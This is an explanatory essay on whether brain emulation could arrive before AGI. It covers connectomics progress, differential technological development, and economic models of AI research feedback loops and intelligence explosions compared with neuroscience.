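# Does AI research compound while neuroscience does not? The feedback asymmetry and the prospects for brain emulation arriving first

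## Brain emulation, AI research and the order in which they arrive

Whole brain emulation, informally called uploading, is a proposed technology for making a computer model of a particular brain that reproduces its wiring and internal dynamics closely enough to behave as that brain would. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that engineers build without copying a brain and that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans can do. According to the study guide *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* treats the two as separate routes to machines more intelligent than people.

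Some people who worry about the dangers of AI would like brain emulation to come first. Whether it could depends on how fast each field moves, and AI researchers can use the products of their research as tools for further research, an advantage that neuroscientists seem to lack.

### What counts as an emulation

The usual definition of brain emulation comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causal dynamics behind them, at some chosen level of detail. Formally, suppose a system's state x changes under inputs I by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its outputs are O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own rule F, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance,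 for the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Brains very plausibly contain chaotic dynamics, so no model would track one exactly for long. The roadmap therefore suggests requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference between a language model and a brain emulation with the example of a model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

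Much of the later argument depends on a hypothesis in the 2008 roadmap. Sandberg and Bostrom propose that builders need a complete database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, but not an explanation of how the whole brain works. On this view, a team could copy a brain without understanding how it produces intelligence.

### Scanning and functionalization

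A 2026 post, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, divides brain emulation into two largely independent problems. Scanning means recording which neurons in a particular brain connect to which, through what synapses (the junctions where neurons pass signals), and how strongly. Functionalization means working out the rules by which neurons and synapses compute and change, so that a computer can simulate the scanned brain. Emulating a particular brain requires both.

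Scanning depends on connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons. The process destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and photograph each section, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces the cells through the images, and people correct its mistakes. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. The post estimates that the wiring diagram would take up about 2 petabytes, at roughly 100 bits per synapse, and the raw images about half a million times as much. Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells but very little of their chemistry, which matters because the proteins at a synapse help determine what it does. Expansion microscopy, a newer method that swells the tissue in a gel until light microscopes can resolve synapses, preserves more of this chemical information.

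Functionalization gets harder as the timescale lengthens. Neuroscientists have good equations for how a neuron responds to its inputs over milliseconds. They understand much less about the molecular machinery that strengthens and weakens synapses over minutes and hours, and that forms and removes whole connections over days and weeks. They also cannot watch these changes happen, because the methods that can resolve synapses across a volume of tissue can image that tissue only once. Most brain models therefore hold the synapses fixed. Such a model can process information for a short while, but it cannot learn or form memories.

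Brain emulation also needs recordings from living animals. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that these recordings supply some of the values that the wiring does not determine, and are later used to test whether the finished model behaves like the brain. As of their 2025 report, nobody had simultaneously recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at single-neuron resolution.

### Where emulation stands in late 2026

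Researchers have had a wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, since 1986. The most advanced simulation of the whole worm, BAAIWorm, reproduces basic locomotion, but its synapses are fixed and it cannot learn. For the fruit fly, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a complete map of a male's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections. No mouse connectome exists. The largest dense mouse reconstruction that Zanichelli and colleagues list covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the brain, and contains some 120,000 neurons. The largest human reconstruction is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and proofreaders had fully checked only 104 of its neurons. Most forecasts for human brain emulation start in the 2040s.

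In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a model of 139,255 fly neurons driving a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) calls the fly the first animal with a working digital brain, but concedes that the model cannot form a memory. Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) says that nobody has uploaded a fly. The map of the fly's brain gives the number of synapses between each pair of neurons, but not their exact strengths and delays or the electrical properties of the cells, so modellers have to guess or fit those.

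Lifelike movement is poor evidence that the guesses are right. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring of a worm to the simulated body of a fly, and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated body walked much like a real fly. Worms have no legs, so the walking could hardly have come from the worm's wiring, and the same doubt applies to any model with a trained component between brain and body.

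### Why some people want emulation first, and others do not

The argument for developing emulation first rests mainly on familiarity. *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, an essay on existential risk from AI, says informally that people more or less know what they are getting with an emulation. An AGI built from scratch might pursue goals that nobody intended, whereas an emulation of a decent person would begin with that person's values, and people have long experience of deciding whom to trust. Copies of trusted people could then supervise AI systems or work on making them safe. Some versions of the argument suppose that emulations would run hundreds of times faster than biological brains, so a project four years ahead of its rivals would have centuries to think about precautions.

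That last supposition looks doubtful. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that an emulation could run at most about five times normal speed, because thousands of processors would have to synchronize after every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time. One emulation would need around 20,000 high-end AI chips, costing roughly $40,000 an hour. These estimates are rough, and better algorithms could change them considerably, but on these figures a workforce of copied experts would be far from cheap.

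The post also questions whether an emulated person would be more trustworthy than an AI system. Developers can inspect a language model's internal states, and they put great effort into training and testing it. Humans are not uniformly trustworthy, and an emulation would face circumstances no human has faced. Small copying errors could also matter, because common antidepressants alter emotional processing and a one-letter difference in a single enzyme measurably affects how people think. If the rules for synaptic change were slightly off, the emulation might come out "effectively drunk or insane".

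The worry about bad copies seems the most serious of these, because it undermines the reason for wanting an emulation. A copied person is attractive because their character is known, but character shows itself over months of learning and reacting to events, and current models cannot handle periods that long. The point about inspection is weaker, because a computer running an emulation would hold the state of every simulated neuron, and anyone who learned how to read that state could inspect it.

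Another objection is that anyone with a copied mind and enough hardware could make it suffer, in as many copies as the hardware could run.

### Differential technological development

Even if it would be better for emulation to arrive first, people may not be able to bring that about. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, introduced differential technological development, the idea that people should at least try to influence the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, and pointed out that for some technologies a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But people can affect how fast technologies develop, and potentially which come first, so they should try to slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous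 ones. For example, vaccines and pathogen sensors should come before biological weapons spread.

In that paper, Bostrom then wanted superintelligence (machine intellect well beyond the human level) to come early, since it would help with other dangers, including those of advanced nanotechnology. He thought that getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer, but he already made an exception for emulation. If it mattered that superintelligence arrive through uploading rather than through AI, having nanotechnology first could help, because it would make uploading much easier.

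Later versions of the idea keep its core but change the emphasis. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) focuses on the relative timing of innovations and adds substitutes to the list of things worth advancing, such as low-emission energy to replace fossil fuels. The approach requires being able to foresee what a technology will do and to change when it arrives, and Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) applies the idea within AI and argues that one organisation can often speed up a useful application alone, whereas delaying a dangerous capability may take general agreement. Pursuing emulation first has some of the same appeal, since a donor can pay for microscopes without anyone else's permission.

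It is hard to decide which technologies are protective. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, remarks that few people today would call work on superintelligence protective, as Bostrom did in 2002, and gives missile shields and brain-computer interfaces as cases where well-informed people disagree. Brain emulation could be another, since people disagree about whether it would be safe and whether research on it would help AI developers.

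Whether a tool changes which technology arrives first depends on how much it speeds up one field relative to the other. In a hypothetical case, AGI needs ten more years of work at today's pace and emulation needs thirty. A tool that doubles the speed of both fields brings AGI in five years and emulation in fifteen. This halves the wait between them, but AGI still comes first. To reverse the order, something would have to speed up emulation more than three times as much as it speeds up AI.

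### The asymmetry

AI tools may well have the opposite effect. AI research seems to have a strong feedback loop, meaning that its output speeds up further output. For example, a better coding model helps its makers build the next one. Neuroscience seems to have little or no such feedback, since a better map of the mouse cortex does not help researchers build a better microscope.

Neuroscience benefits from AI. Januszewski and Jain's team uses neural networks to trace cells through microscope images, which people would otherwise have to do. If the feedback asymmetry holds, such spillovers, in which progress in one field affects the speed of research in another, run mostly from AI to neuroscience. Neuroscience also has a modest feedback loop of its own. Zanichelli and colleagues note that when a brain model fails to match the animal, experimenters can use the failure to decide what to measure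 next. This improves their choice of experiments but does not make the microscope faster.

People draw different conclusions from this. Some think the loop favours AI, perhaps decisively. Each advance in AI may be harder to find than the last, but Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?* cites evidence that the loop could overcome those diminishing returns even without additional chips. Others think emulation could still arrive first. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it, so a large investment might speed it up considerably. AI progress might also stall, and Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes emulation, recommends emulation research as a hedge. It argues that further progress in AI may then require insights from the brain.

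That argument will worry anyone who wants AGI to come later. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that a project that solves between 5 and 95 percent of the problem would mostly give AI developers useful algorithms. The danger is partial emulations, which capture some of what makes brains capable without reproducing a person. If this is right, Sandberg and Bostrom's hope of copying a brain without understanding it fails in practice, and money spent on emulation speeds up AI. In the discussion of that piece, a defender of connectomics replies that mapping the circuits behind human drives such as compassion could teach researchers more about making AI safe than about making it powerful.

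Still others conclude that AI must be slowed first. In the most favourable scenario for emulation in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, governments halt AI development worldwide long enough for emulation to mature. The post estimates about a 1 percent chance that the world agrees to such a halt and emulations also prove useful.

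## The case that AI research compounds and neuroscience does not

If AI research has a strong feedback loop and neuroscience has little or none, AI research may pull further and further ahead. Economists have modeled when this happens and how large the lead becomes.

### AI systems as researchers

The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Newer versions of the argument do not need such a machine at the outset. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe a feedback loop in which AI systems add to the AI research workforce as they get better at research, and the larger workforce then builds better AI systems.

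Better software enlarges this workforce in two ways, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats separately. AI systems can do a larger share of the tasks in AI research, and they need less computing power for the tasks they can already do. A company that halves the computing power each AI researcher needs can run twice as many on the chips it owns, without recruiting or training anybody.

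Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems matched expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading company's computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. Even if efficiency kept improving only at its current pace, this AI workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

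Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* splits the argument into two parts. The arrival of so many automated researchers should cause a jump in the speed of progress. The speed then continues to rise only if their discoveries enlarge the workforce faster than further discoveries get harder to make.

Software improvements also feed back into research quickly. A company can use an improved AI system for research almost immediately, while a better chip design first requires manufacturing and construction that typically take years.

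Human population growth was a slower process of the same kind. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) points out that the population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million at the start of the common era, but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion in 1960. More people could farm more land and think of better ways to farm it, so each generation could feed a larger one. Growth accelerated because the process produced people, who were also its main input.

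### What neuroscience gives back

Neuroscience does not produce neuroscientists in this way. Its findings help later work, but they cannot carry it out. A catalogue of the cell types in the mouse cortex, for example, saves other researchers from compiling one, but they still have to run the experiments. The number of neuroscientists depends mostly on universities and grants. Neuroscientists also use AI tools, but the companies that make those tools would have improved them about as fast without the catalogue.

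Neuroscience has some feedback, as most technologies do. Better chips, for example, run better chip-design software. Chan and colleagues think AI may differ in how much of the work the product takes over. A faster computer helps engineers who still do most of the thinking, while an AI system could eventually do all of it. Neuroscience is closer to the chip example, though its feedback is probably weaker because most of its findings are not tools.

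Giving neuroscientists more money would not create the missing feedback loop. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, argues that extra spending or computing power can speed up AI progress without changing whether each improvement leads to further and larger ones. Similarly, ten times the budget might make neuroscience several times faster while the money lasted, but the discoveries would not themselves increase the next year's staff.

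The clearest exception is a finished emulation. A working emulation of a scientist would be a researcher, and whoever ran it could make copies. Neuroscience would then have produced its own workforce, and much of the asymmetry would disappear. But a wiring diagram without the rules for running it can't do any of a scientist's work, so emulated researchers can't help neuroscience build the first working emulation.

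### The loop through revenue

AI research can also compound through money. Better AI systems bring in more revenue, which companies spend on chips, data and staff to build better systems. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) study this economic loop together with the technological one in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* and find that the two reinforce each other. Growth becomes explosive if their combined strength overcomes diminishing returns.

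*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) explains that the economic loop can run through a whole economy or a single company. For the whole economy, AI would have to raise national output enough to pay for more research, and so far its measured effect on output is small. A single company only needs its own budget to grow, which is already happening and can continue without any visible effect on GDP.

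Much of this loop currently depends on investors. Revenue at AI companies has grown roughly threefold a year, but Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investment pays for most of what the leading laboratories spend. Better models raise investors' expectations, which brings in capital. This is quicker than waiting for profits, but it makes the loop more fragile, since investors can lose confidence while the models are still improving.

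Neuroscience has nothing comparable. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts worldwide funding for basic neuroscience at about half a billion dollars a year, against hundreds of billions for AI. The neuroscience figure looks low and must rest on a narrow definition of basic research, but a broader definition would still leave a large gap. Some neuroscience leads to profitable products, such as drugs, but the companies that sell them have little reason to spend the profits on mapping brains. A wiring diagram of a fly's brain earns almost nothing, so connectomics depends on funders who don't expect a financial return.

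### Returns to research effort and net feedback strength

Feedback alone does not guarantee acceleration, because ideas also get harder to find. Economists often describe the balance between the two with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. Leaving out constants that only set the units, the version for AI software is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, measured by how much research work AI systems can do with a given amount of computing power, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. E is research effort, measured as the effective number of human and AI researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is usually lower, because researchers duplicate each other's work and some problems are hard to divide. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find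 as the software improves.

The equation is easier to understand after dividing both sides by A, which gives the proportional growth rate:

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

If a fixed number of people do the research, the top of the fraction stays the same while the bottom grows, so progress slows. This is normal in research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort.

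Now suppose that AI systems do all of the research on a fixed stock of chips. If the software gets twice as good, the same chips do twice as much research, so effort E is proportional to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^λ / A^β, or A^(λ−β). Writing g for the difference λ − β gives

dA/dt proportional to A^(1+g)

The net feedback strength is g. If g is positive, each improvement in the software raises its growth rate. If g is zero, growth is exponential, and if g is negative, growth slows down. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.4, for example, g is 0.4, and each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by about 32 percent. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, g is −0.1, and each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 7 percent. AI systems do all of the research in both cases, so full automation does not guarantee accelerating growth.

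Many papers instead use the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort, which is above 1 exactly when g is positive. Forethought explains r as the number of times output doubles when total research input doubles. Cunningham and colleagues show that when progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort, so researchers can estimate it from a period when people still did the work. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, though from limited data. Burtsev reaches the same threshold by asking whether a small improvement grows or fades from one generation of AI systems to the next. He divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which research gets harder, which equals r in the simple model above.

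Knowing r is enough to tell whether progress accelerates, but telling how sharply requires g. A field with λ = 0.8 and β = 0.4 has the same r as one with λ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, but its g is four times as large.

In the revenue loop, better software brings in money that buys more computing power for research. Suppose that a company spends its revenue this way and that its revenue rises in proportion to A^η, where η (eta) measures how much customers will pay for better software. Research effort then rises as A^(1+η), because there are more chips and each does more work, and g becomes λ(1+η) − β. In the example with λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, an η of 0.5 is enough to turn g from −0.1 to +0.1, so revenue could sustain a software loop that would otherwise fade. This simplified calculation overstates how quickly the loop works because it ignores the time it takes to build and install chips.

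This kind of model leaves out something on the AI side too, namely gains in the intelligence of individual researchers. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that A measures efficiency, so the model describes an explosion only in the amount of AI labour. Ord regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and presumably would when that was the better use of their time.

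### Neuroscience as a second sector

A similar equation can describe neuroscience:

dN/dt = N^(1−b) A^φ

N is the stock of neuroscientific knowledge and techniques, and dN/dt is how fast it grows. Like β, the exponent b measures how quickly the next discovery gets harder. If b is between 0 and 1, existing knowledge helps neuroscientists make further discoveries, but not enough to keep the proportional growth rate from falling. The exponent φ (phi) measures the spillover from AI. If φ is 0.2, AI software that is ten times as good makes neuroscience about 1.6 times as fast. The number of human neuroscientists stays constant.

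In the other direction, ψ (psi) measures the spillover from neuroscience to AI, so dA/dt is proportional to A^(1+g) N^ψ. The asymmetry claim is that ψ is at or near zero, while φ is clearly positive.

Davidson and colleagues built their model for situations of this kind. They treat research as an innovation network, in which progress in one sector can make research in other sectors more productive. As Cunningham and colleagues summarize the method, one lists in a matrix how many percent faster discovery in each sector becomes when the level of each sector rises by 1 percent. For AI and neuroscience, leaving revenue aside, the matrix is:

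| | 1% better AI software | 1% more neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the speed of AI discovery | 1 + g | ψ |
| Effect on the speed of neuroscience discovery | φ | 1 − b |

Growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is above 1. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix multiplies a particular combination of its inputs, and the largest one here measures how strongly the sectors reinforce each other overall. Since g and b describe growth rates and the matrix describes speeds of discovery, it is convenient to subtract 1 from each of the two diagonal entries, which leaves g and −b and lowers the threshold from 1 to 0.

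If ψ is zero, the matrix is triangular, meaning that all its entries on one side of the diagonal are zero. The eigenvalues of a triangular matrix are its diagonal entries, here g and −b. Because b is positive, only g can be above zero. Neuroscience therefore has no influence on whether AI accelerates, however much it benefits from AI or receives in funding. Cunningham and colleagues find the same structure within AI. They separate the narrow abilities that help with AI research from the broad abilities that matter to the wider economy, and show that only the narrow ones enter the condition for accelerating software progress. Neuroscience would be in the same position as the broad abilities, which "dangle" in their diagram.

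A positive ψ can change the result, but mainly when AI's own loop is too weak to accelerate alone. If g is negative, AI and neuroscience together still accelerate if

(−g) × b < φ × ψ

A lasting 1 percent improvement in AI software eventually leaves neuroscience about φ/b percent further ahead than it would otherwise have been. A lasting 1 percent gain in neuroscience leaves AI about ψ/(−g) percent further ahead. If the product of these two numbers is greater than 1, an improvement in AI leads, through neuroscience, to a larger improvement in AI, and each further round produces a larger one still.

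With g = −0.1, b = 0.5 and φ = 0.2, for instance, the pair accelerates if ψ is above 0.25. At that value, doubling neuroscientific knowledge would make AI research about 19 percent faster, which is a large effect. If ψ were only 0.05, the spillover from neuroscience could determine whether AI accelerates only if g were between −0.02 and 0, where AI is already very close to accelerating on its own. If g is positive, AI accelerates anyway, and the spillover only makes it happen sooner.

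Burtsev finds the same possibility among AI developers. Each developer's feedback loop may be too weak alone, but the group can accelerate if each can use the others' improvements. Small contributions from many sectors can also add up. In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and automating only 5 percent of the research in other sectors produced explosive growth within six years.

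Whether ψ is close to zero is disputed. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* predicts that neuroscience will contribute little to AI, while *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that serious progress on emulation would give AI developers useful capabilities.

### How much neuroscience fits into an AI explosion

If g is positive, A reaches infinity at a definite date in the model. Ord illustrates this with a thought experiment that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose that AI systems do all the work of making computers faster, and that the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI systems then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, by which time there have been infinitely many doublings.

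In the software model, the date depends on g and on the growth rate at the start. Taking A as 1 at the start, the solution is

A(t) = (1 − t/T)^(−1/g), with T = 1 / (g × starting growth rate)

If g is 0.4 and software quality initially grows at 50 percent a year, T is five years. The software is about 6 times as good after two and a half years and 56 times as good after four, and most of the improvement comes in the last few months.

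Neuroscience speeds up as well. Its speed multiplier, m, is the number of times faster it moves than it would with AI tools frozen at their starting level. In the model m equals A^φ, which is (1 − t/T)^(−φ/g). Adding up this multiplier over the whole period gives the amount of neuroscience done by time T, counted in years of work at the starting pace. If φ is smaller than g, the total is

T × g / (g − φ)

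This is a finite number. With g = 0.4 and φ = 0.2, it equals 2T, so neuroscientists average two years of work per calendar year, or ten years of work in total if T is five years. The multiplier rises without limit, but it is only about 1.4 at the halfway point and 2.2 after four years, and by the time it becomes very large, neuroscientists have almost no time left to use it.

By this formula, a neuroscience goal that would take W more years at the starting pace gets done before T only if W is less than T × g / (g − φ). If human emulation has 30 years of work left, and g and φ are as above, it arrives in time only if T is more than 15 years. Halving AI's initial growth rate doubles T and therefore doubles the amount of neuroscience that gets done before T.

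If φ is at least g, the total has no limit. In the model, neuroscientists would then finish any amount of work before T, even if ψ is zero. Neuroscience can therefore keep up with AI in this sense without a loop of its own, if it benefits enough from AI's loop. So even if AI research compounds and neuroscience does not, one also has to show that φ is smaller than g to conclude that emulation comes too late.

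The unlimited total is unrealistic, because no AI system will become infinitely good. A more useful calculation stops when AI software has improved by some finite factor. The following table does this for g = 0.4 and T = 5 years. The last three columns give the amount of neuroscience done, measured in years of work at the starting pace.

| Improvement in AI software | Calendar years passed | φ = 0.2 | φ = 0.4 | φ = 0.6 |
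|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.0 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| 100 times | 4.2 | 6.0 | 9.2 | 15.1 |
| 10,000 times | 4.9 | 8.4 | 18.4 | 53.1 |
| Unlimited | 5.0 | 10.0 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

Even with φ = 0.6, which is well above g, neuroscientists finish only about 15 years of work by the time AI software is 100 times as good, so emulation would still come later if it had 30 years of work left. If a hundredfold improvement is enough to reach a dangerous level of AI, the outcome depends heavily on where the two fields start and hardly at all on whether the total amount of neuroscience work is limited.

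### What the model leaves out

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recounts that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this type to two thousand years of population figures and calculated that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth had followed the curve for a very long time, but the curve gave no way to predict when it would stop doing so. Ord doubts that anyone who works on these models expects AI capability to become infinite. Accelerating growth can describe much of a technology's path and then fail as the technology approaches some limit. Forethought likewise treats acceleration as one stretch of an S-shaped curve that eventually levels off.

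The time each round of the loop takes, which Ord calls the generation time, could impose a limit well before then. If every round takes at least some fixed minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period, so A cannot reach infinity in that period however much each round adds. Training runs for the largest models can take three months or more. Developers may find ways to shorten them, but it is hard to see how they could shorten every step almost to nothing. Ord thinks one plausible course is accelerating growth, then very fast exponential growth at a pace set by machines, and then a plateau.

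A minimum generation time would help neuroscience. Once AI growth settles into an exponential, there is no date T at which time runs out, so the limit of T × g / (g − φ) no longer applies. Neuroscientists would keep working with steadily better tools and could eventually finish an emulation. But by then, AI systems might be far beyond the level people had hoped they would reach only after emulation.

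Other omissions make the outlook for neuroscience worse. In the model, the speed multiplier rises as long as AI improves, but experiments on living tissue take time that better software cannot remove. If the multiplier has a maximum, the work done by time T is at most that maximum times T, even if φ is larger than g. The spillover might also weaken as AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could improve rapidly at tasks with quick and reliable checks, such as optimizing code, but less elsewhere. A would then rise faster than AI's usefulness to neuroscientists.

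Similar bottlenecks could arise within AI research. Cunningham and colleagues describe two necessary computing processes, only one of which AI systems can improve. If each process initially uses half the total computing resources, reducing one's use to zero only doubles overall efficiency. Progress then stalls until AI systems learn to improve the other. Chan and colleagues add that if experiments need proportionally more computing power as models get larger, the limited data suggest that software alone could not sustain an explosion.

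There is no agreed unit for the quality of AI software, and a different scale can change both g and φ. This is less of a problem than it might seem, because if one scale is a power of another, both exponents change by the same factor. The ratio of φ to g then stays the same, and so does the amount of neuroscience done by time T.

The model's most important simplification for the race is its assumption that AI systems do all of the AI research. Systems that can do this may already be AGI, or close to it, so much of the race could be over before the model applies. While people still do part of the research, the feedback is weaker. If effort rises only as A^s, where s is between 0 and 1 and reflects how much of the work depends on AI, then g is λs − β. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.4, g is positive only when s is above one half. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation suggests that the loop is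 not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, though it appears to be getting stronger. During this earlier period there is no date at which AI explodes, and the race depends on how many years of ordinary work separate each field from its goal and how much today's tools reduce that time.

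## The case that emulation can still come first

People who hope emulation will arrive first rely on the period before AI systems do most AI research. Few of them predict that it will arrive first, and most argue that it could, or that emulation is worth pursuing whatever happens in AI.

### What the optimists claim

The most direct case for trying to develop emulation before AGI appears in Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the record of a meeting the non-profit held for thirty researchers near Oxford. According to the record, the strategy works only if AGI is not extremely close, a concerted effort can greatly speed up emulation, and rushing does not create other risks or ethical problems.

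About sixty people attended the next workshop, in Berkeley. In *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, Rao (2024) repeats the aim of reordering the technologies but reports no consensus on the best route and uncertainty about what each route would cost and how long it would take.

Some speakers went further. In 2023 Robert McIntyre of the company Nectome discussed uploading a human brain within five years, and David Dalrymple, then at Oxford, outlined a plan meant to fit a ten-year AI timeline.

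Carboncopies argues more modestly for emulation as a hedge. *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* (Koene, 2024) does not say that emulation will arrive first.

Isaak Freeman, who wrote the 2025 report with Zanichelli and Schons, wants emulation for another reason. According to Machine Heart's *Can We Outsmart AI by Uploading Our Minds*, he thinks uploading is the only viable way for humans to keep pace with AI. But he expects it to take 10 to 25 years and cost $5 billion to $50 billion, which does not imply that it will arrive before AGI.

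Others argue only for emulating small animals, and they could be right even if AGI arrives first. Asterisk's *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains* concedes that over 25 years of work on the worm have had little success, but argues that the task is now possible. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* would also start with the worm, to learn how molecules and neurons produce behaviour.

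Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, took up brain emulation mainly because of the risks from AI. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), he is less sure that emulation would help with those risks, given how fast AI is moving, and recommends it chiefly as a scientific instrument.

Evidence can settle questions such as how near AGI is and how much sooner emulation would arrive with more funding, but not whether people ought to keep pace with machines or whether doing so would justify the risk of creating damaged copies of a person. The case for emulation as a hedge depends on evidence about how likely AI is to stall, and also on a judgment, partly about values, of how much to spend on insurance against an unlikely event.

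### How much work is left

Neuroscience can progress more slowly than AI research and still produce emulation first if emulation is already close enough to completion. It would not need a feedback loop if one large improvement in its tools removed most of the remaining work.

Something like this has happened in connectomics. Schons recounts that in 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, estimated that a complete map of a mouse brain would take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, and paying people to correct the software's tracing another $7 billion to $21 billion. Since then, Google has released PATHFINDER, a program that cuts the human correction about 80-fold, and other groups have improved expansion microscopy and found ways to label each neuron with its own colour. Schons now thinks that five years and about $100 million could be enough, though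 he also gives a figure in the low hundreds of millions, which would still be a more than twentyfold reduction in three years.

If the rest of emulation were like this, AI tools might finish it quickly. Foresight Institute's record describes the goal as "more akin to an engineering challenge". This fits Sandberg and Bostrom's hypothesis that people could copy a brain without understanding it as a whole.

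McIntyre's version of the argument is too optimistic even about scanning. He proposed that a team could scan every synapse in a human brain within a year for less than $100 million. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts the cost at perhaps $4 billion with an optimized form of expansion microscopy, and Schons extrapolates from the mouse to about $100 billion for a first complete human map. If either estimate is right, McIntyre's figure is between 40 and 1,000 times too low.

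A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows what the scan has to record. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it an open question which biological details a faithful emulation needs. At Foresight's 2023 workshop, Renaud Jolivet argued that earlier speakers had overlooked glial cells, the brain's non-neuronal cells, which he put at 80 percent of the cells in the cortex. Barry Bentley reported that in the worm, only about 1 percent of the pairs of neurons whose activity is correlated are joined by a synapse. This is a reason to doubt that a map of the wiring is enough, though it doesn't prove that the map misses most of the communication, because correlated neurons need not influence each other directly. One working group at the workshop expected a complete model including glial cells to take 50 years.

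Scanning is mostly an engineering problem, while functionalization is still largely a scientific one. Faster tracing shortens scanning but does little to shorten functionalization. Researchers cannot say how long functionalization will take, because they might discover that hundreds of kinds of molecule matter.

Some of Foresight's participants would avoid the problem with "lo-fi" methods. One group proposed a roughly $10 million project to record a mouse's whole life on video and audio, train an artificial network to behave like the mouse, and then scan the mouse's brain to check the match. This might well be quicker, but a model trained mainly on behaviour may only be a simulation, like the language model trained on a diary. The case for pursuing emulation first depends on the emulation having a person's values, not merely imitating them.

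The amount of work left also depends on the goal. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) defines a minimal emulation as one that covers nearly all neurons, uses an accurate wiring diagram and several cell types, and runs at the timescale on which neurons fire. A model could meet this definition without being able to learn. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains, so they would not reproduce anyone's memories or personality. A generic emulation could be a great scientific achievement and still be useless for the plan of copying people whom others already trust.

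### What money could buy

Brain emulation is a very small field compared with AI. Fewer than 500 people work on it directly, and Zanichelli and colleagues think the total is below 5,000 even when neighbouring parts of neuroscience, hardware and software are included. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that emulation receives the low tens of millions of dollars a year, while AI receives hundreds of billions, roughly ten thousand times as much. Even basic neuroscience as a whole is small by the standards of the technology industry. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons (2025) puts worldwide spending on it, excluding medical research, at about $8 billion over ten years, and notes that Apple spent 25 times as much on research and development over a similar period.

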